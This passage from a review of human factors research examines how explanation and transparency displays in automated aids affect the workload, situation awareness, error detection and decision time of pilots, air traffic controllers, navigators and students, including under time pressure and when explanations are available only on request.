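A follow-up analysis suggests how the conclusion came to be reversed. The researchers found the weighted sum of the ten measures that best separated the two displays. It identified the display correctly 96.9% of the time, and sums were higher with the opaque display. Multitasking had a large positive weight, so the researchers concluded that pilots multitasked better with the opaque display. But they had already reversed the multitasking scores, so a high sum should mean worse multitasking. Pupil size, which they had not reversed, also had a positive weight, yet they described a high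 sum as a sign of reduced physical strain.

The combined test can't show the direction of the effect either. The researchers first condensed the ten measures into seven components, and the sign of each such component is arbitrary. The published test statistics look like those for a single combined score, whose direction would depend on how the researchers added the components together. The columns in the table of averages may be reversed, but swapping them would also reverse the report's finding on comprehension.

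The multitasking result is weak evidence of a large benefit from transparency. Its η² is .92, a very large effect, yet the average of the four task scores was 71 with the panel and 70 without it. The researchers do not define the coefficient, and according to the 2024 description of the simulator, work to validate a multitasking measure was still under way. The safest reading is that the panel made no clear difference to how hard the work was.

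### Understanding now and predicting what comes next

At intervals, the simulator froze and the screen went white while the pilots answered questions on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each score ran from 0 to 1. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
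| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Return looks at tracking | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Return looks at resource management | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Viewing time on resource management while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The researchers found significant effects on overall awareness from the display (p = .005, η² = .29), the handover (p < .001, η² = .58) and their interaction (p = .012, η² = .24). They conclude that comprehension and projection were better with the opaque display.

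The average comprehension scores support this. They were 0.13 lower with the panel when handovers were forced, but only 0.03 lower when handovers were voluntary. One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks the aid had recently automated. Pilots who flipped the switches themselves already knew the answer. When handovers were forced, pilots had to notice the switches change in the lower left corner, and the panel on the right may have drawn their eyes away when that happened.

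Projection scores were more than twice as high with the panel, the opposite of what the researchers conclude. They scored some numerical answers by their distance from the correct value, so if high projection scores meant large errors, the opaque display would have done better. But they state that higher scores always meant better awareness, and they conclude that transparency supports projection.

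Even a real gain in projection might matter little in flight. The paper's one example of a projection question was how many seconds remained until the simulator's next prompt for a workload rating.

### Voluntary and forced handovers

The kind of handover made a bigger practical difference than the display did. Communications scores averaged 69 with voluntary handovers and 44 with forced ones (p < .001). A pilot who gets the radio back halfway through a message may have missed the call sign, which could explain part of the gap, though the researchers did not test this.

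Comprehension was also much better with voluntary handovers, at 0.84 compared with 0.64. The question about recently automated tasks probably raised the voluntary score, because people tend to remember their own actions. Perception was slightly better with forced handovers (p = .020), perhaps because pilots had fewer suggestions to consider.

Taken together, the measures of trust differed significantly by type of handover (p = .002, η² = .34) but not by display (p = .098). Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly between handover types. The only individual measure that did was how much pilots watched the resource management task while the aid was doing it. They spent an average of 26% of viewing time on it with forced handovers and 13% with voluntary ones (p = .049). The researchers treat less watching as a sign of more trust, and describe pilots' reliance on the aid as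 better calibrated with voluntary handovers.

Monitoring less might also be a mistake when the aid is only 80% reliable. A pilot who may get a task back at any moment has good reason to monitor it. The aid's reliability was constant, so the experiment couldn't test whether pilots relied on it more when it was more reliable.

A sister study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), did vary reliability. On the same simulator, 17 Army pilots could choose whether to use automation, and they used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used it either. Pilots who used the automation more got better task scores but did not feel less busy. Pilots were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was high. Letting pilots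 choose therefore does not ensure that they base their use of an aid on how well it works, although the five-minute runs gave them little time to learn its reliability.

Forced handovers can still be valuable when a pilot misses something critical, because the crew may be too busy to read a suggestion. In *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, Brand and Schulte (2021) tested an assistant for military helicopter crews that first drew attention to a neglected task, then simplified it, and took it over only as a last resort. In simulated missions, the assistant prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown.

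The pilots considered 93% of the 45 interventions examined appropriate, but they clearly understood what kind of help they were getting in only 78% of them. Brand and Schulte recommend more transparency, such as announcing in advance how the crew and the assistant will share the work.

### Competition for the pilot's eyes

Vogl and colleagues attribute the higher workload to the extra panel that pilots had to scan. Their account draws on multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources. Three of the four tasks depended heavily on vision, and so did the explanation. A spoken explanation would have interfered less with the tracking task but more with the radio task.

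The eye-tracking data fit this account better than the workload measures do. With the panel on screen, pilots looked back at the tracking task about 19% less often (p = .009) and at the resource management task about 12% less often (p = .025). But tracking scores did not fall, and system monitoring, which should suffer most from a missed glance, improved slightly. Pilots may have had visual attention to spare or less need to look back. The researchers do not report how long anyone looked at the panel, so it is unclear whether pilots were looking at it instead of the tasks, or whether they used it at all.

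A small but real drop in performance could easily go unnoticed in these scores. Suppose a pilot looks at the panel for one second in every ten and can't see the warning lights during that time. A light has a 10% chance of coming on during a look, in which case it goes unseen for half a second on average. The average reaction slows by only 0.05 seconds, or one point on the monitoring score.

If the pilot instead looks for three seconds in every 30, the panel takes the same share of viewing time, but the average delay triples to 0.15 seconds. An explanation that people can absorb in short glances should therefore interfere less than one that needs a long look, even if total reading time is the same.

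### Information, layout, constant presence or practice

The experiment compared one complete panel with no panel, so if the panel did distract pilots, the results can't show whether the explanation itself or something else about the panel was the cause.

The information may have been of little use. A pilot struggling with four tasks probably knows it already, and a plot of estimated workload doesn't help balance the fuel. An explanation of a fault or a conflict could save work that the workload plot couldn't. The settings might also have created extra decisions.

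The layout may also have raised workload, since the explanation was far from the switches it explained. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no added workload overall in their review, but they report that the effects of transparency varied with how well designers had integrated the information into the main displays. Marking the workload limits beside the switches might have required less scanning than a separate panel.

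The panel also stayed on screen throughout each run, although its information mattered mainly around a handover. By contrast, two studies of German helicopter assistants found benefits from transparency. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) found that situation awareness improved when the assistant communicated more about its behaviour. *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) found improvements in both awareness and performance.

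The version that Brand and Schulte describe puts a message on the crew's existing displays when it intervenes, and announces by voice any task it takes over. Good results from such assistants are consistent with both the layout and the constant-presence accounts, but do not show which factor matters more, because the assistants also differed from the Army aid in their tasks and in what they explained.

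Limited practice may also have affected the results. The Army pilots had to score at least 60% on every task before continuing, and then had one short practice run with each version. With more experience, they might have learned when to look at the panel, or learned to ignore it. The researchers varied the order of the runs, which stops practice from favouring one version but doesn't make up for the pilots' inexperience with the display.

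A follow-up study could distinguish between these accounts by adding three versions of the panel: one of the same size with a meaningless moving plot, one with the workload limits beside the switches, and one that appeared only at handovers. If the meaningless plot did as much harm as the real one, the cause would be the extra moving display rather than the explanation.

### Opaque and voluntary by default

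Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default for demanding Army flying. They would keep transparency for training, rehearsal, quieter phases of flight and pilots who ask for it. They would allow forced handovers in emergencies if the system gives a clear justification and a quick way to take back control.

Their data give moderate support to voluntary handovers, mainly because communications scores were much better, but only weak support to opaque displays. With voluntary handovers, the opaque display had an advantage of 3.6 points in resource management and 0.03 in comprehension, while the transparent one had an advantage of 15 points in communications and 0.18 in projection. Workload ratings for the transparent display were slightly lower after the run but slightly higher during it. The researchers do not report direct tests between these two versions,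 so some of the differences may be chance, but they give little reason to remove the panel. The experiment also did not test an explanation that pilots could call up on demand.

The recommendation is riskier for aids that diagnose faults or recommend a course of action. The Army aid made mistakes while doing its tasks, and pilots heard static when it set the radio wrongly, but the researchers did not measure how often pilots caught them. They also had no correct answer for scoring a pilot's decision to accept or refuse a handover. An explanation of a doubtful diagnosis might be worth some extra scanning if it exposed an error, but this experiment could not measure that benefit.

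## Experiments that vary time pressure, risk and explanation directly

Much of the evidence on how explanations interact with deadlines and errors comes from students and online volunteers rather than pilots or controllers. These participants do tasks far simpler than flying an aircraft or managing traffic, but researchers can collect thousands of decisions from them, set how often the aid is wrong, and change the deadline, the stakes and the explanation separately. Experiments with professionals have often lacked wrong advice or a short deadline, and they rarely have enough participants to measure error detection well.

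### Choosing a vehicle

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has used one task in many of these experiments. Participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. A map shows both vehicles, with figures for how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. Lower is better for all three, and percentages show how much each counts on that mission. Symbols mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its path. An aid recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts the advice or picks the other.

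Suppose one vehicle would use 40 units of fuel and the other 45, but rain on the first one's path adds 10, so the second would use less. If the aid's calculation omits the rain, it may recommend the wrong vehicle. The basic display shows only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. A fuller display adds bar graphs of the aid's figures, with a symbol and a number above each bar for every condition included in the calculation. Anyone who compared the graph with the map would see that the rain was missing.

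In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 100 missions with each display and had up to 25 seconds for each decision. The aid was wrong on 25 of every 100 missions.

| Average | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
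| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the second row. Per 100 missions, students with the fuller display wrongly refused about four fewer good recommendations, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such choices, helps to explain this pattern. It separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong, from bias, which is how readily they accept advice of either kind. Sensitivity is

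**d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)**

where z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The fuller display significantly increased sensitivity, but it also made students readier to accept advice. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that if their bias had stayed the same, they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice. The explanation did improve their judgement, but their greater willingness to agree used up nearly all the gain in error detection.

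The group found much the same in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which also varied the aid's reliability. People accepted 94% of correct advice with a fuller display and 88% with a less detailed one. They rejected about as much wrong advice overall with either display. With the less detailed display, people refused more correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one, but the fuller display removed that difference. Explanations may therefore prevent fewer unnecessary refusals in aviation, where aids in service should be more reliable than those tested.

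*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which participants could choose how much explanation to see on some missions. When the researchers chose the display, students again accepted more correct advice with the fuller one, but their overall accuracy did not improve. An analysis that pooled the group's experiments with this task still found improvements in accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

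### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With the shorter deadline, participants used the aid less accurately and rated their workload higher. The fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. As in the other experiments, most of the improvement in accuracy came from accepting correct advice rather than catching wrong advice.

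In the 131-student test, students took about 14 seconds per mission when they practised without the aid, and about 11 with it. The 25-second deadline was therefore long enough for most decisions, while the 12-second deadline would have cut many short.

Explanations can still be useful when time is short, even if they don't reduce the effect of time pressure. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85% with the long deadline and from 72% to 77% with the short one. Time pressure still lowers accuracy by eight points, but the explanation prevents five mistakes in every 100 decisions at either deadline. If the real results followed this pattern, someone with 12 seconds to decide would be better off with the explanation.

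That result counts against a general rule, suggested by some designers of aids for controllers, of hiding explanations whenever operators are in a hurry. But it doesn't show that an explanation would help a pilot who has five seconds to begin a manoeuvre. There must be a point at which operators have too little time to read anything, and an experiment with two deadlines can't show where it is. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process a detailed explanation.

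Pilots and controllers also have other work to do while they consider advice, and in a cockpit this usually coincides with time pressure. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, explanations in an earlier experiment did not offset the harm from a second, unaided task either.

### Raising the stakes

People might read an explanation more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used payments to make some missions riskier than others. Some participants had a more transparent display than others. Participants could pay to check the automated aid's advice with a calculator.

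On high-risk missions, participants verified more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload. The more transparent display did not affect workload or make decisions more accurate. However, participants with that display verified less and, unlike the others, did not spend extra time on high-risk missions.

Loft and colleagues consider the savings in time and checking a benefit. Pilots also checked less with NASA's emergency landing planner, but the case for a benefit is stronger here because Loft's aid was sometimes wrong. If the skipped checks had been catching many errors, accuracy should have fallen noticeably. A small drop could still have gone undetected, and it may matter a great deal when each error endangers an aircraft.

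It is harder to judge whether people who saw explanations should have slowed down on risky missions. Not slowing down was harmless if the explanation gave them the information they would otherwise have spent the extra time finding. If it only made them feel sure sooner, it removed a useful precaution.

The effect of risk may not be robust. In the first of two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues also cut students' bonuses more for mistakes on high-risk missions, but this changed neither accuracy nor decision time. The bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so the result is weak evidence of how a crew would behave with lives at stake.

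### Confidence labels and reminders to check

In the 131-student test, 67 of the students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate. In each 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them, although they clearly paid attention to them:

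| Average, students with labels | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. This was also true with the fuller display, where the "highly confident" label still made students miss more errors.

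These results seem to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, in which a live confidence display helped pilots. The results probably differ because the icing aid's low-confidence advice was usually wrong. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good strategy, and some pilots reported using it.

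That strategy fails when low-confidence recommendations are still right 60% of the time. A student who accepted every recommendation would be right on 75 missions in 100, while one who rejected all the "somewhat confident" ones would be right on only 65 (45 accepted correctly and 20 rejected correctly). At most, the label can tell people when to check more carefully, so its value depends on how good they are at checking. The researchers suggest that it might help more when people have other tasks, as the pilots in the icing experiment did, and can't check everything.

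*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct prompt. When participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, they received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the aid more accurate with either the basic or the fuller display, but the fuller display itself again improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload. Making a check easier seems to work better than telling people to do it, and a controller with seconds left can't take more time.

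### Extra information without a recommendation

People might think harder if they are shown the evidence without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw bars showing the system's final figures, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5% of missions.

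Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and sped up decisions by about a second. Extra information significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. Students examined the information slightly more carefully when they had no recommendation, correctly judging whether it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 93% when they had one. That difference is statistically significant but too small to justify removing the recommendations.

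The effect on time was less straightforward:

| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds |
| Final figures | 19.9 seconds |
| Final figures and how the system calculated them | 15.7 seconds |

Students were over four seconds faster with the most detailed display than with the intermediate one, and they rated their workload lower. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the display's simple graphical symbols. The display also made checking easier because it showed each step, so students only had to check that the right symbols and numbers were there. When shown only a final figure, they had to find the relevant conditions on the map, redo the sum and compare the answers.

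The students in the two groups with extra information may have decided more slowly partly because of a question they had to answer. After each mission, they had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate, which gave them a reason to check it before choosing a vehicle. The group without extra information wasn't asked this, so it is fairer to compare the two more informative displays with each other. But everyone had 60 seconds per mission, so the experiment doesn't show which display would work best under a tight deadline.

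### Reasons that changed nothing

Participants in Patton, Wickens and colleagues' *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) had to gather evidence over time and remember it, whereas the vehicle task keeps all the evidence on the screen. They steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile and either hunted them or shadowed their movements. The other ships moved whenever the participant did, and about a quarter of their moves were random. After between 5 and 35 moves, the participant named the hostile ship and its behaviour.

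From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the 126 participants in the analysis also saw a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed their own ship on 13 of the previous 15 moves.

The aid raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75%, although participants would have reached 87% by always following it. The stated reasons had no significant effect on accuracy or on the number of moves. When the aid was wrong, participants followed it 74% of the time with reasons and 68% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons increased trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

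Participants probably read the reasons. When the text first appeared, they paused for an average of 2.3 seconds before moving, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous step. The group without reasons showed no such delay.

Patton and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. Participants may have had so much to remember that they could not also use the text. Or the text may have described something they could already see. Once they had identified the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time with or without the text.

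The reason was also hard to verify. To check the claim about 13 of the last 15 moves, a participant would have had to remember how both ships had moved each time. This may be why participants rejected only about 29% of the aid's wrong choices, while students in the vehicle task, who could check everything on the screen, rejected more than 70%, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. A trail showing each ship's recent path might have helped more than a sentence about it, but Patton and colleagues did not test one.

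The ships' positions changed constantly, but participants could take as long as they liked between moves, so the lack of benefit came from the demanding task rather than a short deadline.

### Navigators who understood more but took longer

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 professional ship navigators interpreted the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and running aground. They saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

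Navigators had better situation awareness when the system was more transparent, and their workload did not increase. Transparency also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simpler traffic. But they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. The researchers warn developers to use such displays carefully in time-critical work.

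Careless design probably doesn't explain the delay. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed the display in workshops with five. In the experiment, navigators only had to interpret what the system was doing, so the results don't show whether their better understanding would have led them to stop a dangerous manoeuvre, or whether the delay would have made them act too late.

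Navigators given more explanation may also be less inclined to act. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that adding layers of explanation did not improve every level of situation awareness, and they noticed a tendency toward passive decisions.

Results from nuclear power suggest that the location of the explanation matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed plant operators. In the first two, operators performed better when they were given information about what the automation was doing, mainly beside the equipment it controlled. In the third, the automation ran whole procedures and had separate displays. The benefits disappeared, and operators became worse at noticing when the plant departed from normal. The type of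 automation had also changed, so the separate displays may not have been the only cause.

### Searches replaced and searches added

The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency, six of which asked people to respond to an aid's proposals. None of those six found a change in workload. Transparency improved decision accuracy in several of them and reduced it in none. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises it as finding that transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, but also made people depend more on the automation.

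The review gives weaker support for using explanations in cockpits and control rooms. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and only four used experts. Two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts, which leaves one study of nuclear plant operators and one of airline pilots.

The review's results on response time were also inconsistent: among the studies of proposals that reported it, one found slower responses with more transparency, two found faster ones and one found no difference. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an influential example of the last result, participants performed better with more transparency and took no longer. However, the aid was wrong on three of every eight missions. Such frequent errors would give people a strong reason to check the advice even without an explanation, so the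 explanation could save them a lot of work.

An explanation takes time to read, but it can also replace a search that the person would otherwise have made. If reading takes R seconds, and the explanation replaces a share s of a search lasting S seconds, the change in decision time is

**R − sS**

Three invented cases show how the same four seconds of reading can either save time or cost it:

| Case | Search without explanation | Share replaced | Change in decision time |
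|---|---|---|---|
| The display does sums that the operator would have done | 10 seconds | 60% | 2 seconds faster |
| The display explains something the operator can mostly see already | 10 seconds | 10% | 3 seconds slower |
| The operator would have accepted the advice without checking | 0 seconds | None | 4 seconds slower |

The fuller vehicle display resembles the first case, because it did arithmetic that students would otherwise have done themselves. The text about hostile ships fits the second case, and the navigators' display probably does too, since the navigators could see the system's decision and plan without its reasoning. A pilot who obeys a collision-avoidance command as the procedure requires is an example of the third. None of these experiments measured how much searching the explanation replaced, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. Researchers could test it with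 eye tracking.

If the account is right, how much time an explanation adds depends partly on the deadline. An operator with 25 seconds might spend ten of them checking, and a good explanation could shorten that check. With only five seconds, the same operator might skip the check, so the explanation would save no checking time. A finding that explanations add no time to an unhurried task therefore can't be assumed to hold for an urgent one.

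When a display replaces a search, users may also miss errors that the search would have exposed, and decision times don't measure this. In the vehicle task, students could spot an error only by comparing the aid's figures with the map, and the fuller display made it easier to decide without looking at the map. That may be why they became faster and accepted more good advice but caught hardly any more errors. Showing the aid's value for each condition beside the original value might keep the time saving and make the comparison almost as quick as reading the explanation.

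## Explanations on request, in training and after the shift

Operators may be too busy to read an explanation, so the display could show it only on request, or operators could study the aid's reasoning before or after work. The Army researchers recommended both for pilots, and many of the controllers who tried heat maps in Toulouse saw more use for explanations in training. Either approach would keep the screen clear during an emergency. But operators would need to know when to ask for an explanation, or to remember what they learned in training when the aid goes wrong.

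### Students who could choose

Tatasciore and colleagues tested explanations on request in two experiments with the vehicle task, in which students accept or refuse an aid's choice between two uncrewed vehicles. The aid was wrong on 20% of missions. On 100 missions, the researchers decided whether students saw the basic display or the fuller one, which shows how the aid reached its figures. On another 50, the students chose which display to see.

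| | 73-student experiment | 88-student experiment |
|---|---|---|
| When students chose | After a six-second look at the mission, before seeing the advice | At any point in the mission, by clicking a button |
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Across both experiments, students chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed hard. The 73 students rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing, and the average was 5.5 when they chose the fuller display and 3.9 when they didn't. Higher stakes made no significant difference.

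Students were no more accurate when they could choose than with either fixed display. The 73 students accepted 91% of correct advice when they could choose, 92% with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. The share of wrong advice they rejected did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected the choice to help, because people who ask for information should be more likely to read it carefully. That may still be true on individual missions, but the experiments can't show it because students asked more often on missions they found hard, where they were probably more likely to make mistakes anyway.

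The fuller display did not improve overall accuracy in these two experiments, so there was little to gain from letting students choose when to see it. To check whether this result was due to chance, the researchers pooled the data with those from four earlier experiments. Across all six, the fuller display did help students tell right advice from wrong, but the gain came from accepting more right advice. Students did not reject significantly more wrong advice, and they became readier to agree with the aid. Even students who always knew when to ask for the display might therefore have caught few extra errors. All six experiments used much the same task, so pooling them gives a more precise estimate for that task but does not make it more applicable to a cockpit.

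Practice with explanations may matter more than being able to choose when to see them. In the 88-student experiment, the fuller display made no measurable difference in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, students who had it were faster and more accurate than students who had the basic display. Each comparison involved only about 30 students per display, but the results suggest that an operator who requests an explanation once a month may never learn to read it quickly.

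### The cost of asking

Deciding whether to ask takes some attention too. The 73 students rated their workload higher after the missions on which they could choose, although they had done only half as many of them. The 88 students reported no such increase. This may be because they got the basic display unless they clicked for more, whereas the 73 had to choose before every mission. Tatasciore and colleagues note that they also measured workload differently in the two experiments.

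Asking for the fuller display was easier in these experiments than it would be in most cockpits. The researchers made it appear without delay and add little clutter because people in a preliminary study had been reluctant to ask for it. Pilots using NASA's planner, by contrast, had to go through several menus to reach the weather and charts.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 20 of every 100 advisories, and reading an explanation raises the operator's chance of catching an error from 50% to 70%. Reading the explanation takes four seconds, and deciding whether to request it takes one second.

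| When the operator reads the explanation | Errors caught | Time spent per 100 advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 seconds |
| Every time | 14 | 400 seconds |
| On 41 advisories, chosen without any clue to which are wrong | 11.6 | 264 seconds |
| On 41 advisories, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones | 13.2 | 264 seconds |

Operators who request explanations with no sense of which advice is wrong cut the time spent by about a third but keep only about 40% of the benefit. Those who request them mostly for wrong advice save the same amount of time and keep 80% of the benefit. The value of a request button therefore depends heavily on whether operators can sense which advice is wrong.

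### Hard cases and wrong advice

The students asked for help with missions that looked hard, but an aid can also be wrong when the decision looks easy. If a diversion aid is using an old wind report, the crew may see one airport with a light crosswind and several worse options, and nothing about that choice would prompt them to ask for an explanation.

Operators have a better reason to ask for an explanation when they disagree with the advice, but they won't disagree if they have made the same mistake as the aid. The 88 students could see the advice before deciding whether to ask, so they could have asked whenever it looked doubtful, but they caught no more errors than when they had no choice.

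People may also misjudge how well they can manage without help. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing operators a difficulty score for each decision, perhaps based on their own past performance. The score might help people who overestimate themselves, but it would not show them that a wind report is outdated. An automatic warning that the report is three hours old would alert the crew even if they suspected nothing.

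### What controllers saw of the UK agents

Controllers in Britain have tried to work out why an AI agent acts as it does by watching it manage traffic. Procter and colleagues asked them to comment aloud as each of two agents, Hawk and Falcon, ran a simulated sector. The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The controllers only watched, with no traffic of their own and no deadline for accepting or refusing an instruction. The results therefore show what controllers can learn from a display when they give it their full attention, which they would not do during a busy shift.

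The display circled the aircraft that had influenced the agent's decision in colour and listed the agent's recent instructions in a corner. For Falcon, it also drew each aircraft's planned path. Falcon looks for an efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector, then finds the other aircraft this path affects, and any that those affect in turn, and plans for all of them together. Hawk had no such plans to display, so the controllers had to guess what it would do next from what it had already done.

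The circles showed why Hawk was overly cautious about a faster aircraft behind a slower one, but not why it kept steering an aircraft that could have navigated for itself. This suggests that a circle can show why the agent acted when the reason was another aircraft, but not why it failed to act. Falcon's plans might have helped a controller understand such failures, given time to interpret them.

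The agents made mistakes, unlike many of the aids in these experiments. Instructors graded them on three 30-minute exercises from NATS's trainee course (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). In January 2025, both agents were unsatisfactory on safety. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination, but not in safety.

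Neither agent let aircraft get closer to each other than the required minimum. But the course teaches trainees to keep aircraft safe even if the aircraft receive no further instructions, and the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's exercises. A controller could easily miss such a failure on a display of planned paths, because the paths may stay well apart as long as every later instruction arrives on time. Procter and colleagues do not say how many of the agents' mistakes the controllers noticed or which version of Hawk they watched.

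The controllers' trust depended on patterns in an agent's decisions as well as on single decisions. One controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. A controller who sees one proposal at a time, between radio calls, would find such a pattern much harder to spot.

### A replay for training and a plain screen for live traffic

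Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, has separate displays for study and for live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* explains that Mallard plans by simulating the next hour of traffic and looking for conflicts. When it finds one, it identifies the type, such as two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height, and tries standard solutions in a fixed order. It might move both aircraft into parallel lanes or tell one to descend. It then simulates the whole sector again to check that the change has not caused another conflict. The simulations can include different winds, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.

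The detailed display replays this process. It links each conflict to its type, the solution that Mallard chose and the resulting changes to the plans. Controllers can drag a timeline backwards and forwards to see what would have happened. In one example, they can see that an aircraft will descend through another's path in about 13 minutes.

The live display leaves most of this out. It shows the proposed paths, the points at which aircraft will need instructions, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers can still ask for the reasons. Mallard's developers think showing the full reasoning during routine work would impose an "unnecessary cognitive burden". They intend the replay for learning how the agent behaves, finding cases where it chooses badly, and reviewing a session with an instructor.

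This division makes sense for Mallard's explanations, because a list of solutions it tried and rejected takes a long time to read, and a controller mainly needs to know whether the proposed plan is safe. But the developers have not yet tested either display with controllers. Explanations on request also do little to help a controller catch a plan based on a wrong aircraft speed, because the plan will look safe and the controller will have no reason to question it.

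A review after the shift comes too late to change that shift's decisions, but it could help with later ones because it can collect errors that any one controller would rarely see. Suppose an aid gives each controller 40 proposals per shift and 1% of them are wrong. A controller would meet about two errors in five shifts and might miss both. In a centre with 50 controllers, the aid would make about 20 errors per shift, and instructors could pick the most useful ones for teaching.

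If the aid is wrong in half the training cases, controllers may come to expect far more errors than it really makes and reject good advice. Controllers also learn the right answer when they review a case, which can make an error look more obvious than it was at the time. A good test would be to train some controllers on replays that include errors and give others the same amount of ordinary practice. Both groups would then manage live simulated traffic using the plain display, with the aid making a few wrong proposals.

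### European guidance on timing and detail

EASA expects developers to provide explanations in advance and on request. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, it asks them to decide when each explanation will be available, based on the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. Users should be able to request an explanation or more detail and, where the system allows it, adjust the level of detail. The developer must ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid.

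| Timing | What EASA suggests |
|---|---|
| In training | How the system works, and any changes the airline has made to it |
| Before the system acts | Warning of actions that affect the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, so that they don't startle the crew |
| While it acts | Information about long-term effects on the operation |
| Afterwards | Reasons that the user requests, or that the system held back because time was short |

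EASA calls the knowledge that people gain in training "latent explainability", because they can use it later to work out why the system has acted. This is probably the only kind of explanation that suits the fastest decisions. A pilot with five seconds to obey a collision-avoidance command has no time to read why TCAS chose a climb, but can know from training that the other crew may have a matching command to descend.

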